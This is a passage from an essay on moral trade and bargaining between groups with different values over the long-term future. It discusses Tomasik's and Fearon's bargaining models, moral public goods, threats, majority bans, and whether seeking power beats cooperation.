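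Ord defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. Two charities that swap a car for a website redesign aren't engaged in moral trade, even if their directors disagree about ethics, because the swap depends only on what each charity needs. He calls a trade "pure" when both parties consider the outcome morally better. He also counts mixed cases, such as when Victoria pays a stranger to give up meat and the stranger is glad of the money.

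Even people with opposite views can trade. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against a gun-control bill, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. If both think well of the charity Oxfam, they can give it the $2,000 instead of funding campaigns that work against each other. Suppose each believes that their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other's. Each then thinks the two campaign donations together do as much good as $500 to their own side. They should still accept the trade if a dollar for Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for their campaign.

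Ord notes that there is little trade of this kind. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, suggests that each side may overrate its own campaign, and that opposing organisations rarely cancel each other out exactly. Planned Parenthood, for instance, serves patients as well as lobbying for abortion rights. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect some of the obstacles to shrink, because superintelligent negotiators could easily search for deals and draw up contracts that nobody can break.

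### How the parties divide the gain

A party will freely agree to a deal only if the deal is at least as good for that party as the default, which is what would happen without a deal. Many deals usually pass this test, and bargaining theorists try to pick one of them.

In Tomasik's main example, two groups are racing to build the first artificial general intelligence, which would let the winner impose its values everywhere. Deep ecologists want to keep wild ecosystems as they are, including the suffering in them. Animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering, even if most wild habitats disappear. Each group scores victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so if their chances are equal, each has an expected score of 50.

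The welfarists could instead offer to remove only 60% of the suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals don't depend on. They would keep some members of every species and add lifelike robots or simulations that don't suffer. Tomasik supposes that each side would find this about 60% as good as victory, so both would get 60% of the value of victory for certain instead of an expected 50%. Both gain because each side can get what it wants most without taking away much that the other values.

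To choose among the possible deals, he uses the *Nash bargaining solution*, the division that maximises the product of the parties' gains over what each would get without agreement. For illustration, he assumes that if the welfarists get a value of *A*, the most the ecologists can get is 100 − *A*²/100. If the race is even, the solution maximises

(*A* − 50)(50 − *A*²/100),

which gives *A* ≈ 61 and leaves the ecologists with about 63. The same method works when the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning:

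| Welfarists' chance of winning | Expected values from the race (welfarists, ecologists) | Values from the bargain (welfarists, ecologists) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50, 50 | 61, 63 |
| 20% | 20, 80 | 33, 89 |

(Tomasik compares values two points apart and so puts the second bargain at about 34 and 88.)

The weaker side gains from the bargain but still ends up with much less than the stronger side. Tomasik admits that this conflicts with the idea that everyone deserves an equal say, and he sees no way around it. Know-how can also increase a side's share. Suppose one group wants only staples, and another group, with twice its power, wants only paperclips. Dividing resources by power gives the staple group a third. If it knows how to fit paperclips inside its staples, it can offer to do so in return for more than a third.

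### When one side is easily satisfied

Groups lose least by compromising when one of them wants little, as in the deal that gives environmentalists the Earth and utilitarians the distant galaxies. If a group that would be almost perfectly content with a common-sense utopia keeps the Milky Way, a group that values resources linearly can take the rest and give up one galaxy in 20 billion. Each side gets a value of almost 1, compared with an expected 0.5 from an even contest for total control. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes a version of this deal in which humans keep the Milky Way and the rest of the reachable universe is used to produce pleasure.

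The groups don't have to be equally strong for both to gain. If the linear group has only a 1% chance of winning a contest, it expects 0.01 from fighting and the contented group expects 0.99. The same division raises both to almost 1. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare the linear group to a collector who badly wants every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait. He has a small fraction of the world's wealth, but he can buy most of the coins because nearly everyone else would rather have his money.

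How much the contented group can demand depends on what it would have without a deal. If it might lose everything in a contest, a guaranteed home is very valuable to it. If it already owns half the galaxies securely, it is almost fully satisfied, and the linear group has to offer it something else in exchange for the galaxies it doesn't need. One contributor to an online discussion among utilitarians therefore thought that an easily satisfied group with equal power would probably still insist on half. The contributor suggested solving this by having the easily satisfied group accept fewer galaxies in return for greater security.

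The deal also assumes that the contented group doesn't mind what happens elsewhere. Someone horrified by galaxies filled with nothing but pleasure will not feel she has got nearly everything she wanted, and might try to ban using galaxies this way.

Groups that want more than one galaxy can often trade too. Some may want rocky planets to live on, while others want to preserve beautiful regions of space. Some care especially about our own solar system, or about getting resources soon. A group that dislikes risk could trade distant galaxies, which aliens may already have settled, for a smaller number of nearby ones.

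### When both sides want everything

The hard case has two groups with linear views, neither of which values the other's favourite use of resources. An even division gives each group a value of 0.5, which is also the expected value of an even chance of winning everything. Tomasik makes the same point about paperclips and staples, where a group with two-thirds of the power is indifferent between two-thirds of the resources and a two-thirds chance of all of them. Dividing leaves a side worse off only if it could have been sure of winning. If fighting would destroy resources, both sides gain by dividing.

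An even split between two equal groups is just good enough for each to call the future mostly great, provided that the other group's half is no worse than empty space. With three equal groups, each gets only a third. A group that accepts an even split when it had a 90% chance of winning gives up 0.4 in expected value, so the stronger side will usually ask for more than half.

Some groups would rather gamble than compromise, even at equal odds. Tomasik imagines an agent who thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. With all the available matter *M*, it could make a brain worth *M*², but with half, only one worth *M*²/4. An even chance of getting everything is therefore worth *M*²/2 to it, twice as much as a guaranteed half. He thinks such agents are rare. Two of them could still avoid a destructive fight by agreeing to toss a coin for the universe.

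Two sides with linear views can do better than simply dividing resources if they need different things. Tomasik suggests that makers of paperclips would want planets rich in iron and carbon, while people who run simulations of happy lives would want stars for energy, so the two groups could trade planets for stars. The sides can also look for a *hybrid good*, a single use of resources that both value highly. If hedonists want bliss and the other side wants wisdom, they could create beings who are very blissful and very wise.

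Let *h* be the value that each side gets from a unit of resources put to the hybrid use, when its own favourite use is worth 1. If all the resources go to the hybrid, each side gets *h*. Two equal groups therefore prefer it to an even division only if *h* is greater than 1/2, and *n* equal groups only if *h* is greater than 1/*n*. If *h* = 0.7, each of two groups gets 0.7 from the hybrid instead of 0.5 from an even division.

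Two sides with unequal shares can both gain by using the hybrid for only part of the resources. Suppose one side would otherwise have 80% and the other 20%. The stronger side won't agree to use everything for a hybrid with *h* = 0.7, since that would lower its value from 0.8 to 0.7. But they could put half the resources into the hybrid and half into the stronger side's favourite, which would give the stronger side 0.35 + 0.5 = 0.85 and the weaker side 0.35.

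With more groups, a hybrid can be a large improvement on a division, yet each group can still miss out on most of the possible value. If ten equal groups find a hybrid with *h* = 0.2, each gets twice as much as it would from a division, but only a fifth of what it would get from controlling everything. Because *h* can't exceed 1, two groups can at most double their value, and a hundred groups could gain a hundredfold only if one use of resources were nearly ideal for all of them.

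Whether good hybrids exist depends on how much better the best options are than the rest. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that there will usually be a good hybrid for two linear views, because the most efficient way to satisfy each view may be very specific. If the best arrangement of matter for producing bliss is a thousand times as good as almost any other, changing it to produce wisdom as well would probably lose most of the bliss. Fat tails would therefore make both sides lose a lot by compromising, just as they would make a pleasant future fall far short of the best one. If several quite different lives come close to the best, both sides could accept a blend without losing much.

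People with similar values can have less to trade with each other than people with different values. In an example from Moorhouse and MacAskill, Annie and Bob both care most about worship but have different gods, while Claudia cares mainly about the environment. Nobody can worship both gods in the same act, so Annie and Bob compete for the same resources. Either of them could more easily make a deal with Claudia, perhaps by worshipping in a way that doesn't harm forests.

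Similar values may reduce the loss even when the two sides have little to trade. Suppose two utilitarians disagree about which kind of bliss is best, but each thinks the other's favourite is 30% as good as his own. An even division of resources then gives each of them 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65 of the value he would get if everything went to his own favourite. If Annie thinks worshipping Bob's god is worthless or wicked, she gets no such benefit from their common interest in religion.

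### How many resources the right view would control

If the right moral view is linear and good hybrids are rare, the share of attainable value that the future achieves will be close to the share of resources that the view's supporters control. Rising wealth helps them only up to a point, because very rich people may spend most of their money on wants that aren't altruistic.

Moorhouse and MacAskill roughly guess that if 1 in *N* people hold the right altruistic view when the bargaining takes place, they will make up about 10 in *N* of the people whose wants are roughly linear. If everyone who holds the right view has roughly linear wants, this amounts to assuming that about one person in ten has linear wants of some kind. The other nine settle for a small amount each and trade the rest away.

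On this guess, a view held by one person in a thousand would guide about 1% of resources. It would need one person in twenty to guide half of them. The factor of ten reflects how unusual cosmic ambitions are today, and Moorhouse and MacAskill say it could shrink. Superintelligent advice might persuade many more people to adopt linear views, and people with enormous wealth may satisfy all their smaller wants and turn to collecting galaxies. If everyone had linear wants, the view held by one person in a thousand would guide only a thousandth of resources.

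### When and how people bargain

The same people can strike very different bargains at different times. Suppose ten billion people have equal claims to the 20 billion reachable galaxies, so each has two. A woman who is poor today would fill her galaxies with monuments to herself. She values each galaxy at 1 and a secure, comfortable life at 100, so she would gladly trade both galaxies for comfort now. Once everyone is rich, she already has that comfort and has no other wants that are easy to meet. A buyer might then have to give her two other galaxies in exchange for hers. A person with linear altruistic aims therefore has reason to bargain early, while other people still have urgent wants that take few resources to meet.

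Other groups have reason to wait. Tomasik thinks the movement to reduce wild-animal suffering is small but could grow a great deal, so he wouldn't accept an early compromise that gave it little. In his model, welfarists who settle when they have a 20% chance of winning get a payoff of 33, while those who wait until the odds are even get 61. Waiting is also risky. Tomasik compares it to Groupon's decision to turn down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010. By 2012, the company was worth less than that.

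Factions would find it hard to bargain once they had spread far through space. The Virgo Supercluster is 110 million light years across, so a congress at its centre would need about 110 million years to receive delegates from the edge and send its decisions back. Tomasik thinks it would be easiest to reach an agreement before the first probes leave Earth. The factions could each take a region of space, or send the same mixed set of instructions everywhere, so that no faction gained by expanding faster.

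The choice of procedure can matter as much as the date. Under majority rule, a group with 51% of the votes may decide how to use all the resources, while a bargain weighted by power would leave the other 49% with something. Moorhouse and MacAskill also distinguish procedures that give people what they want from procedures that pool their best guesses about what is right. If ten groups want different things, giving each a tenth of the resources may be the best anyone can do. But if they are trying to answer the same moral question, they may prefer to compare their evidence and put all the resources towards the answer it best supports.

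### Paying together for what everyone values a little

People who want different things for themselves may still share some weaker moral concerns. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor build on this in Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026). A *moral public good*, such as an end to factory farming, is something many people want to exist for moral reasons, no matter who pays for it.

Suppose 1,000 people each have one unit of resources. Each person values a unit spent on their own projects at 1, and a unit that anyone spends on the shared good at 0.01. A person acting alone would give up 1 to gain 0.01, so nobody contributes to the shared good. If everyone contributes their unit, each gets 1,000 × 0.01 = 10, ten times as much as from spending it on their own projects. In general, *N* people who value the shared good at a fraction *m* of their own projects do better by all contributing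 whenever *N* × *m* is greater than 1.

Unlike a hybrid, the shared good doesn't have to be nearly ideal for anyone, and the gain grows with the number of people who take part. If a million people each own a galaxy and value the shared good a thousandth as much as their own projects, pooling their galaxies to produce it makes each of them a thousand times better off.

Whether such a deal is a large loss depends on which of a person's values it is judged by. If one of the 1,000 people controlled all the resources, she would spend them on her own projects and get a value of 1,000. The cooperative outcome achieves only 1% of that, though acting alone would achieve 0.1%. Judged only by the shared moral concern, the deal achieves everything possible, because all the resources go to the good that everyone values.

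Davidson and colleagues also give a fuller model, in which each person's utility is

√*x* + 0.025*y* + (5 × 10⁻¹²)*g*.

Here *x* is the person's spending on basic goods such as food and shelter, and *y* is their spending on private projects, such as simulated copies of themselves. *g* is what everyone together spends on the shared good. Total wealth is $100 trillion:

| Who decides | Basic goods | Private projects | Shared good |
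|---|---|---|---|
| One person who owns everything | $400 | almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people, each acting alone | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people, acting together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

A person acting alone spends $400 on basic goods, because each further dollar would add less to her utility than the 0.025 it adds when spent on a private project. She spends nothing on the shared good, because a dollar of it adds only 5 × 10⁻¹². If everyone agrees to match her, each dollar she gives to the shared good raises $10 billion and adds 0.05 to her utility. That is twice what she gets from a dollar spent on a private project, so she stops funding private projects and cuts her spending on basic goods to $100. Her utility rises from 260 to 505.

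In this model, people value their own projects five billion times as much as the shared good, so the deal needs at least five billion participants. Davidson and colleagues consider ratios of a few thousand or a few million quite plausible, and ratios of a few billion somewhat plausible. They therefore favour spreading power widely, as long as people can coordinate.

Coordination is difficult because each person does better by letting others contribute. Suppose 1,000 people each have one unit to spend, and a unit spent on a shared good is worth 1% as much to each person as a unit spent on her own projects. If everyone contributes, each person gets 10. If one person keeps her unit while the other 999 contribute, she gets 9.99 + 1 = 10.99. A contract that takes effect only if everyone signs removes this incentive, but a single refusal voids it. A contract that needs 90% of the signatures can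 survive some refusals, but each person may then hold out in the hope that enough others will sign. Davidson and colleagues calculate that the 90% contract would take effect only about 33% of the time in this example. With 100 million people and a value of 0.001%, it would almost never take effect, even though each signer would pay $1 for a benefit worth $900.

Someone who expects such a contract might even alter her own mind to stop caring about the shared good, so that nobody asks her to pay. For these reasons, Davidson and colleagues prefer governments that tax people and spend the money on shared goods that voters choose. Taxation solves the free-rider problem by forcing people to pay, including some who don't value the goods.

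They also discuss *evidential cooperation in large worlds*, which needs no contract. A person treats her choice as evidence about what similar minds elsewhere in the universe will choose, even though she can never contact them. If she pays for the shared good, she should expect many of them to pay too, and she values what they create. She can't free-ride, because keeping her money is evidence that they will keep theirs. This reasoning could persuade even a dictator to pay, but it depends on a disputed theory of rational choice and on how closely the decisions of distant minds match the person's own.

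The gains from compromise depend on what people want as well as on how well they can coordinate. Some people may spend a fixed share of their income on moral causes, however much good each dollar does. Davidson and colleagues think this fits how people behave today, since donors rarely change how much they give when they learn that some charities are unusually effective. A deal that multiplies the effect of every dollar wouldn't lead such people to spend more on the shared good.

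Spreading power can even reduce spending on the shared good. Suppose each person wants only one unit for herself. A dictator with a million units keeps one and spends 999,999 on the shared good, while a thousand people with the same total keep a thousand and spend 999,000. The difference is small here, but it becomes large if private needs take up most of what people have.

People might also agree on the wrong thing. Davidson and colleagues mention harsh punishment of wrongdoers, which they think would be bad, and vast nature reserves in space, which they think would have no value. Smaller coalitions might be more attractive than universal ones. A nationalist who values his nation's benefit 100 times as much as a universal good would rather pool resources with a billion compatriots than with ten billion people worldwide, because 100 × 1 billion is more than 10 billion. Much therefore depends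 on which concerns people share. If those concerns are close to what is best, people who care about them only slightly could still create a near-best future.

### Whether a partial victory is worth half or almost nothing

The utilitarians who compared civilisations by total happiness in online discussions also argued about compromise. Some thought that an AI with partly utilitarian values could achieve about half as much as a fully utilitarian one. It might use half of the reachable universe to create happiness and the other half to pursue some other ambitious view, leaving a few planets for ordinary human life. Their opponents replied that a powerful system optimising for anything other than happiness will produce almost none, so a partly utilitarian future would be worth orders of magnitude less than a fully utilitarian one.

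The two sides were partly describing different arrangements. If the AI divides the universe, the utilitarian half is as good as it would be in a fully utilitarian future, whatever happens in the other half. If the AI uses every galaxy for a single blend of goals, the outcome depends on *h*, which may be tiny. One opponent conceded that a real division would be worth about half, but doubted that anyone would achieve it. The contributor who estimated 10¹⁵ accepted the case for partial victories, and concluded that utilitarians should care about the expected weight given to their values.

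Even that weight may not bring a proportional share of resources. Some contributors imagined a moral parliament, in which each view has delegates in proportion to its support. Utilitarians with 10% of the delegates may get nothing if the majority's policy always wins, but 5% might be enough to get them more than half of what they want if the other delegates are easily satisfied and willing to trade.

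Supporters of partial victories also thought them much more likely than complete ones, because the people who build powerful AI will face pressure to accommodate several views. If a complete victory is worth 1 and has a 2% chance, its expected value is 0.02, while a half-victory worth 0.5 with a 10% chance has an expected value of 0.05. One opponent thought compromise between agents with different values was less likely than a single agent taking control or powerful agents coming to share the same goals. The main supporter became less confident after hearing this.

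In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi use the possibility of division to argue against a broader assumption they call *Dichotomy*. This is the claim that almost every likely future is either extremely good or nearly worthless, and that nothing people do can produce one in between. If Dichotomy were true, preventing existential catastrophes would be almost the only way to improve the long-run future.

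One reply is that different groups may end up with different parts of space, roughly in proportion to their power when settlement begins, so only some galaxies would be put to the best use. Individuals may also divide their own wealth between selfish and moral aims. If value grows in proportion to the resources put to the best use, giving the group with the best values 11% of the galaxies instead of 10% would add about one hundredth of the attainable value, even if it prevented no catastrophe.

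On a bounded view of value, a modest share of resources may be enough to get close to the limit, so dividing resources between groups need not lead to intermediate values. MacAskill and Assadi point out that it still can if other groups create bad things, because the total value could then be anywhere from fairly good to terrible.

Their reply rebuts the claim that intermediate futures are impossible, but Dichotomy could still be roughly right if such futures are improbable. That depends on how power is distributed when people settle space. If one group usually wins control of everything, most futures will be close to one extreme or the other, even though the groups could have divided the galaxies in any proportion.

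## Whether cooperation is more stable than a contest for control

People who disagree about the best future can try to take control of it instead of sharing it. Someone who was sure of winning would usually get more of what she wants that way, so the case for agreement depends on the odds. Suppose that an attempt to impose her ideal succeeds with probability *p* and gives her a value of 1, and that failure gives her nothing. An agreement holds with probability *q* and gives her a share *s* of the same value, but nothing if it breaks down. She does better with the agreement when

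*q* × *s* > *p*.

Suppose *p* is 0.1, *q* is 0.8 and *s* is 0.3. The agreement is then worth 0.24 and the attempt 0.1, so the attempt would attract her only if her chance of winning were above 24%.

If a broken agreement returns everyone to the contest at the same odds, the agreement is worth *q* × *s* + (1 − *q*) × *p*. This is more than *p* whenever *s* is more than *p*, so even an unreliable agreement is worth trying. Reliability matters when a breakdown leaves her worse off, for instance because she disarmed and her rivals didn't.

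Conflict also destroys things, and the winner may be wrong about what is good. The table adds these complications one at a time, again with invented numbers:

| Assumption added | Contest | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| Conflict destroys a fifth of the value | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| Her ideal is mistaken and really worth only 0.4 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Her rivals' ideals are worth 0.2 rather than nothing | 0.18 | 0.21 |

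Her mistake reduces the value of both options by the same proportion, so doubt about her own values doesn't by itself favour agreement. In the last row the two options are close in value, because it matters less there who controls the galaxies. If her rivals' ideals were better than hers, she would have reason to hope that they won.

MacAskill and Moorhouse see no reason why people with correct moral views would be more likely to win a contest of force. MacAskill thinks the winners may be worse than average, because people who become dictators are more likely to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic. A dictator also never has to listen to opposing arguments, so he is less likely to discover his mistakes.

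### Making defeat less costly

Suppose two equal groups are racing for control. Either could raise its chance of winning from 50% to 60% by neglecting safety, at some risk of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. The risk it would accept depends on what the loser gets:

| Value to the winner | Value to the loser | Largest risk of disaster worth taking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 16.7% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 6.3% |
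| 1 | 0.9 | 1.0% |

A group that would be content with one galaxy and is sure of keeping it has little reason to gamble. Two groups that both want everything can't each be promised 90%, but they can still lower the stakes, for example by requiring the winner to leave the loser a third of the resources. Winning is then worth 2/3 and losing 1/3, and the largest risk worth taking is again about 6.3%.

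Research on war gives this idea some theoretical support. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational states fight when a settlement could spare them the cost. Suppose state A would win a war against state B with probability *p*, and the war would cost them fractions *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> of what is at stake. If neither side likes gambling, both prefer peace whenever A's share lies between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. In Fearon's example, two people are dividing $100, and each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of taking it all. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

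Fearon measures the costs of fighting relative to the stakes, so lower stakes leave more room for a bargain. If each person is sure of $25 and only the other $50 is in dispute, fighting for it is worth $5 to each. The splits that both prefer to fighting then cover 80% of the disputed sum, up from 40%. Making the fight cheaper has the opposite effect. If each person pays $5 to fight for the whole $100, only splits between $45 and $55 remain. A guarantee to the loser therefore makes a race most stable if it doesn't also reduce the damage from fighting.

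Fearon's historical cases illustrate how bargains fail, but they don't test whether making defeat milder prevents wars. A guarantee also doesn't protect the loser if the winner can ignore it afterwards.

### Why bargains fail

Fearon finds two main reasons why rational states might fail to reach a settlement that both would prefer to war. One is that each side has private information and a motive to misrepresent it. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russia's leaders refused to compromise because they thought Japan was too weak to attack. Japan's leaders knew far more about both armies, but they couldn't correct the mistake because the Russians had no reason to believe mere assertions, and revealing their plan of attack would have made it less likely to work.

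The other reason is that states can't always commit to keeping a bargain. Suppose a declining group has a 70% chance of winning control now but only a 20% chance later, nearly all the value lies in the later period, and each side would lose 20% of the total value by fighting. War now is worth 0.5 to the declining group. A permanent deal that gave it 0.6 and the rising group 0.4 would be better for both. But the declining group fights now, because once the rising group is stronger, it can demand nearly everything from a rival for whom war would then be worth nothing.

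Fearon points out that a group whose rival is gaining power fears the peace it will later have to accept, even if it doesn't expect an attack. He thinks this fear made German leaders more willing to risk war in 1914, as Russian power grew. Russia could have promised restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced the promise.

A large first-strike advantage creates a similar problem. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Let *p*<sub>f</sub> be A's chance of winning if A attacks first and *p*<sub>s</sub> its chance if B does. If *p*<sub>f</sub> − *p*<sub>s</sub> is greater than *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>, no division keeps both sides from attacking, even though both would prefer many possible divisions to war.

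Tomasik is more hopeful because most contests repeat. In computer tournaments run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, strategies did well if they began by cooperating and answered betrayal with betrayal. Tomasik considers the race to build the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) a one-off contest, but notes that it has many intermediate steps at which rivals can cooperate. However, the threat of retaliation can't protect cooperation if betrayal leaves the victim unable to retaliate, as when one of Fearon's gunslingers kills the other. A rival would be just as unable to retaliate against someone who had gained permanent control of the future.

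Some disputes also seem impossible to divide. Two groups can split the galaxies, but each may insist on a single constitution for all of them. Fearon doubts that many issues are truly indivisible, because states can link issues or take turns. Powell (2006) argues that apparent cases of indivisibility are commitment problems. Tomasik adds that offers of money can make people less willing to compromise over something sacred to them, though they may give it up in return for something else sacred.

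*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong post, applies Fearon's theory to a race for superintelligence. It claims that both of his mechanisms, especially the commitment problem, create a significant risk of war before any state succeeds. But the theory can't predict how likely such a war is. The article *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war began is like explaining why a coin landed heads.

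### Treaties that enforce themselves

MacAskill thinks advanced AI could solve the commitment problem. Two countries could write a treaty and train an AGI to understand and enforce it. They would build all their military and police systems to uphold the treaty, and store copies of the AGI in several places. As the enforcing systems learned and changed, the countries could reload the original AGI to check that the systems still had the same goals. Each country would need to verify what the other's systems were built to do, which requires a much better understanding of AI than people have now.

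Distance makes verification harder. Tomasik asks what would stop the inhabitants of a remote galaxy from destroying the inspectors sent to check on them. He suggests settling every galaxy with a mixture of factions, so that each can watch the others locally. Even then, he doubts that complex minds would keep the same goals for billions of years, and galaxies that rarely communicate might come into conflict.

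Agreements would need less enforcement if attacks usually failed. MacAskill tentatively thinks that star systems will probably be easier to defend than to conquer. An attacker would have to move its forces across many light years, and defenders could see them coming well in advance. A cloud of dust around the system could destroy ships travelling near the speed of light, and the defenders could threaten to ruin whatever the attacker hoped to capture. On Fearon's account, an advantage for defenders widens the range of stable bargains. But that advantage protects whoever arrives first, whether or not they got there under a fair agreement.

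### The case for seeking control

If only a narrow range of futures is good by someone's values, and other people won't come to share those values, she might conclude that she should gather as much power as possible. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer this argument with a calculation in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*.

Suppose that people's values don't converge, and that one person has a billionth of the world's power. The future is on course to have a hundred-millionth of the value it would have if she controlled everything. This is more than her share of power because she may be able to trade or influence important decisions. If she spends her life seeking power and increases her share a hundredfold, the future will have a millionth of that value. If power tracked wealth, this would be like turning $400,000 into $40 million, since the world's wealth is about $400 trillion.

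Now suppose that many different kinds of beings would converge on the same moral view. The future then has an 80% chance of surviving the near-term risks and 10% of the best feasible value if it does. Raising the chance of survival by 0.001 percentage points adds a millionth of the best feasible value in expectation. Raising the value of surviving futures by slightly more than a millionth of the best feasible value adds the same amount. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that a lifetime of ordinary work on these problems can achieve more than that.

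Nobody has measured what one person's work adds, but the figure isn't absurd. If ten thousand people together raised the value of surviving futures by one percentage point, each would add, on average, 0.8 millionths of the best feasible value.

The reply also depends on how likely convergence is. Let *b* be its probability and *g* the gain from ordinary work if it happens. Suppose that ordinary work achieves nothing without convergence, that seeking power achieves nothing with it, and that full value matters equally in both cases. Ordinary work is then better when

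*b* × *g* > (1 − *b*) × 10⁻⁶.

| Gain from ordinary work if values converge | Probability of convergence needed |
|---|---|
| ten millionths | 9% |
| one millionth | 50% |
| a tenth of a millionth | 91% |

Someone who gives broad convergence only a 10% chance would need her ordinary work to add more than nine millionths. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves doubt that most people will converge on the correct view and act on it. Their reply requires only that a reasonably high fraction of beings do so, which is more likely but far from assured. The calculation understates the case for ordinary work in one respect, because better bargaining institutions would help even people whose values never converge.

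MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that the argument fails for people who are already extremely powerful. If someone with 1% of the world's power could raise that share to 10%, and the value of the future by her standards rose in proportion, she would gain far more than she could through any ordinary work. Such people are also the best placed to seize control. For them, the stronger reasons against trying are that they might fail, that a conflict would do damage, and that they might be wrong about what is good.

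The reply is also about individuals. If people in one nation or religion would converge with one another but not with outsiders, the same reasoning might support seeking power for the whole group, which starts with much more than a billionth. MacAskill and Moorhouse think such convergence is unlikely. Not every group can increase its share at once, and rivals who notice one group's attempt may seek more power too.

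### Threats

An agreement reached through threats can be stable and still leave the world worse off. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so she threatens to mistreat many animals unless he gives her resources. If Bob yields, the resources go to something he considers worthless. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, the animals suffer. Either way, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without Alice.

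People with the best values may also be the least willing to threaten others, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carries out a threat.

Suppose that people spend a fraction *f* of all resources on carrying out threats and put the rest to the best use. If a unit of bad counts *w* times as much as a unit of good, the value of the future is

(1 − *f*) − *w* × *f*.

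| Weight of bads relative to goods | 1% of resources spent on threats | 5% of resources spent on threats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 100 | −0.01 | −4.05 |

Taking moral uncertainty into account, MacAskill tentatively estimates that bads such as suffering deserve 4 to 10 times the weight of goods. With those weights, the future stays mostly great if threats use 1% of resources, but may not if they use 5%.

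MacAskill and Moorhouse also judge how likely trade is to produce a mostly-great future on each kind of moral view, if executed threats use a small but meaningful share of resources:

| Moral view | Prospect of a mostly-great future |
|---|---|
| Good has a limit, goods and bads are summed jointly, and bads don't count heavily | Likely |
| The same, but bads count heavily | Unlikely |
| Good and bad have similar limits and are summed separately | Unlikely, with a value of zero at most |
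| Good has a limit, bad has none or a much larger one, and they are summed separately | Unlikely, and probably negative |
| Linear, and bads don't count heavily | Uncertain, and unlikely if linear views can't share resources |
| Linear, and bads count heavily | Unlikely |

The third verdict is at most zero because a very large civilisation would come close to both limits, which would cancel out. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that if society could prevent such threats, trade would fall short only on linear views. That seems too optimistic about views that sum goods and bads separately, because on those views one star's worth of suffering can make a future much worse, whatever caused it. On these views, preventing threats would help only if society also prevented nearly all other serious harm.

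It is unclear how often people would carry out threats. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that there is little public research on the question and that they haven't studied it in depth. An executed threat resembles a war in that both sides would usually have preferred some deal that avoided it. Fearon's account suggests that threats might still be carried out if the target doubts they are serious, or if either side wants a reputation for toughness. Fearon notes that small nations sometimes fight wars they expect to lose in order to show that they are hard to subjugate. Better information might make executed threats rarer. Unbreakable contracts could make them rarer or more common, because they could enforce a peaceful bargain or bind someone to carry out a threat.

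MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that everyone would accept a law against threats, or that such a law would last. Existing laws forbid threats of violence and release people from some contracts they signed under duress, but they don't forbid every demand backed by something the other person would dislike. For example, Bob may lawfully tell Alice that he will be sad unless she gives him money, even if his sadness would distress her. Someone would also have to decide whether refusing to do good counts as a threat. A group that expects to gain from threats will want a narrow definition, though it might accept a broad one if it feared becoming a target.

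### Majority bans and concentrated power

A government strong enough to forbid cruelty can also forbid things of great value. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that a majority could ban what a minority values most, even if the majority gains little from the ban. For example, most rich countries today make it a crime to distribute MDMA or psychedelics. They say a minority values these drugs highly, though most people don't, and the drugs are arguably not very harmful to society.

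Suppose a minority owns 5% of the galaxies and wants to fill them with blissful artificial minds. Most other people find the idea distasteful and vote to forbid it everywhere. If the minority is right about what is valuable, and value grows in proportion to the resources used, the ban destroys 5% of the attainable value to satisfy a mild preference. The majority might not have wanted the ban if it had been required to compensate the minority.

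Constitutional rights could protect such uses, or the groups could bargain over bans instead of voting on them. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that people may be more willing to accept a fair procedure now, because nobody yet knows what they would want after long reflection. Once people know which side they are on, a majority has reason to repeal the protection. Making the constitution hard to amend can prevent this, but it also makes mistakes hard to correct. A general right to do as one likes with one's own galaxies would also need limits, because an absolute right would protect people who fill them with suffering.

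Concentrated power makes it less likely that anyone with the right values takes part in the bargain. Suppose one person in a thousand has the right values and rulers are chosen at random. A group of ten rulers has a 1% chance of including such a person, a group of a thousand has a 63% chance, and a group of five thousand has more than a 99% chance. Real rulers are not a random sample, and one person with the right values may have too little influence to matter, but a dictatorship removes most of the chance that such a person is included.

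The usual remedy is to divide power among several countries or institutions. MacAskill doubts that this balance would survive very rapid progress in AI, because even a small lead might become decisive. Countries would then have to agree on limits before they knew who was ahead. A country that expected to win would have reason to delay an agreement, and one that expected to fall behind would be tempted, like Fearon's declining state, to attack before it weakened.

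### Competition that nobody steers

Even if nearly everyone wanted the same future, they might not get it. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how evolutionary forces, rather than anyone's decisions, could determine where humanity ends up. If groups that ignore an agreement grow faster than those that keep it, they may eventually own most of the resources. Ideas can also spread because they are catchy or hard to abandon, whether or not they are true.

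The economist Robin Hanson questions how much anyone can influence such a world. In *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*, he criticises altruists who plan as though nobody else were trying to shape the distant future. Living things have competed for billions of years to make later organisms resemble them, and nations, religions and firms now do much the same. Anyone with a plan for the distant future should therefore expect rivals to undermine it. Most competitors lose, so even keeping pace for a while can count as success.

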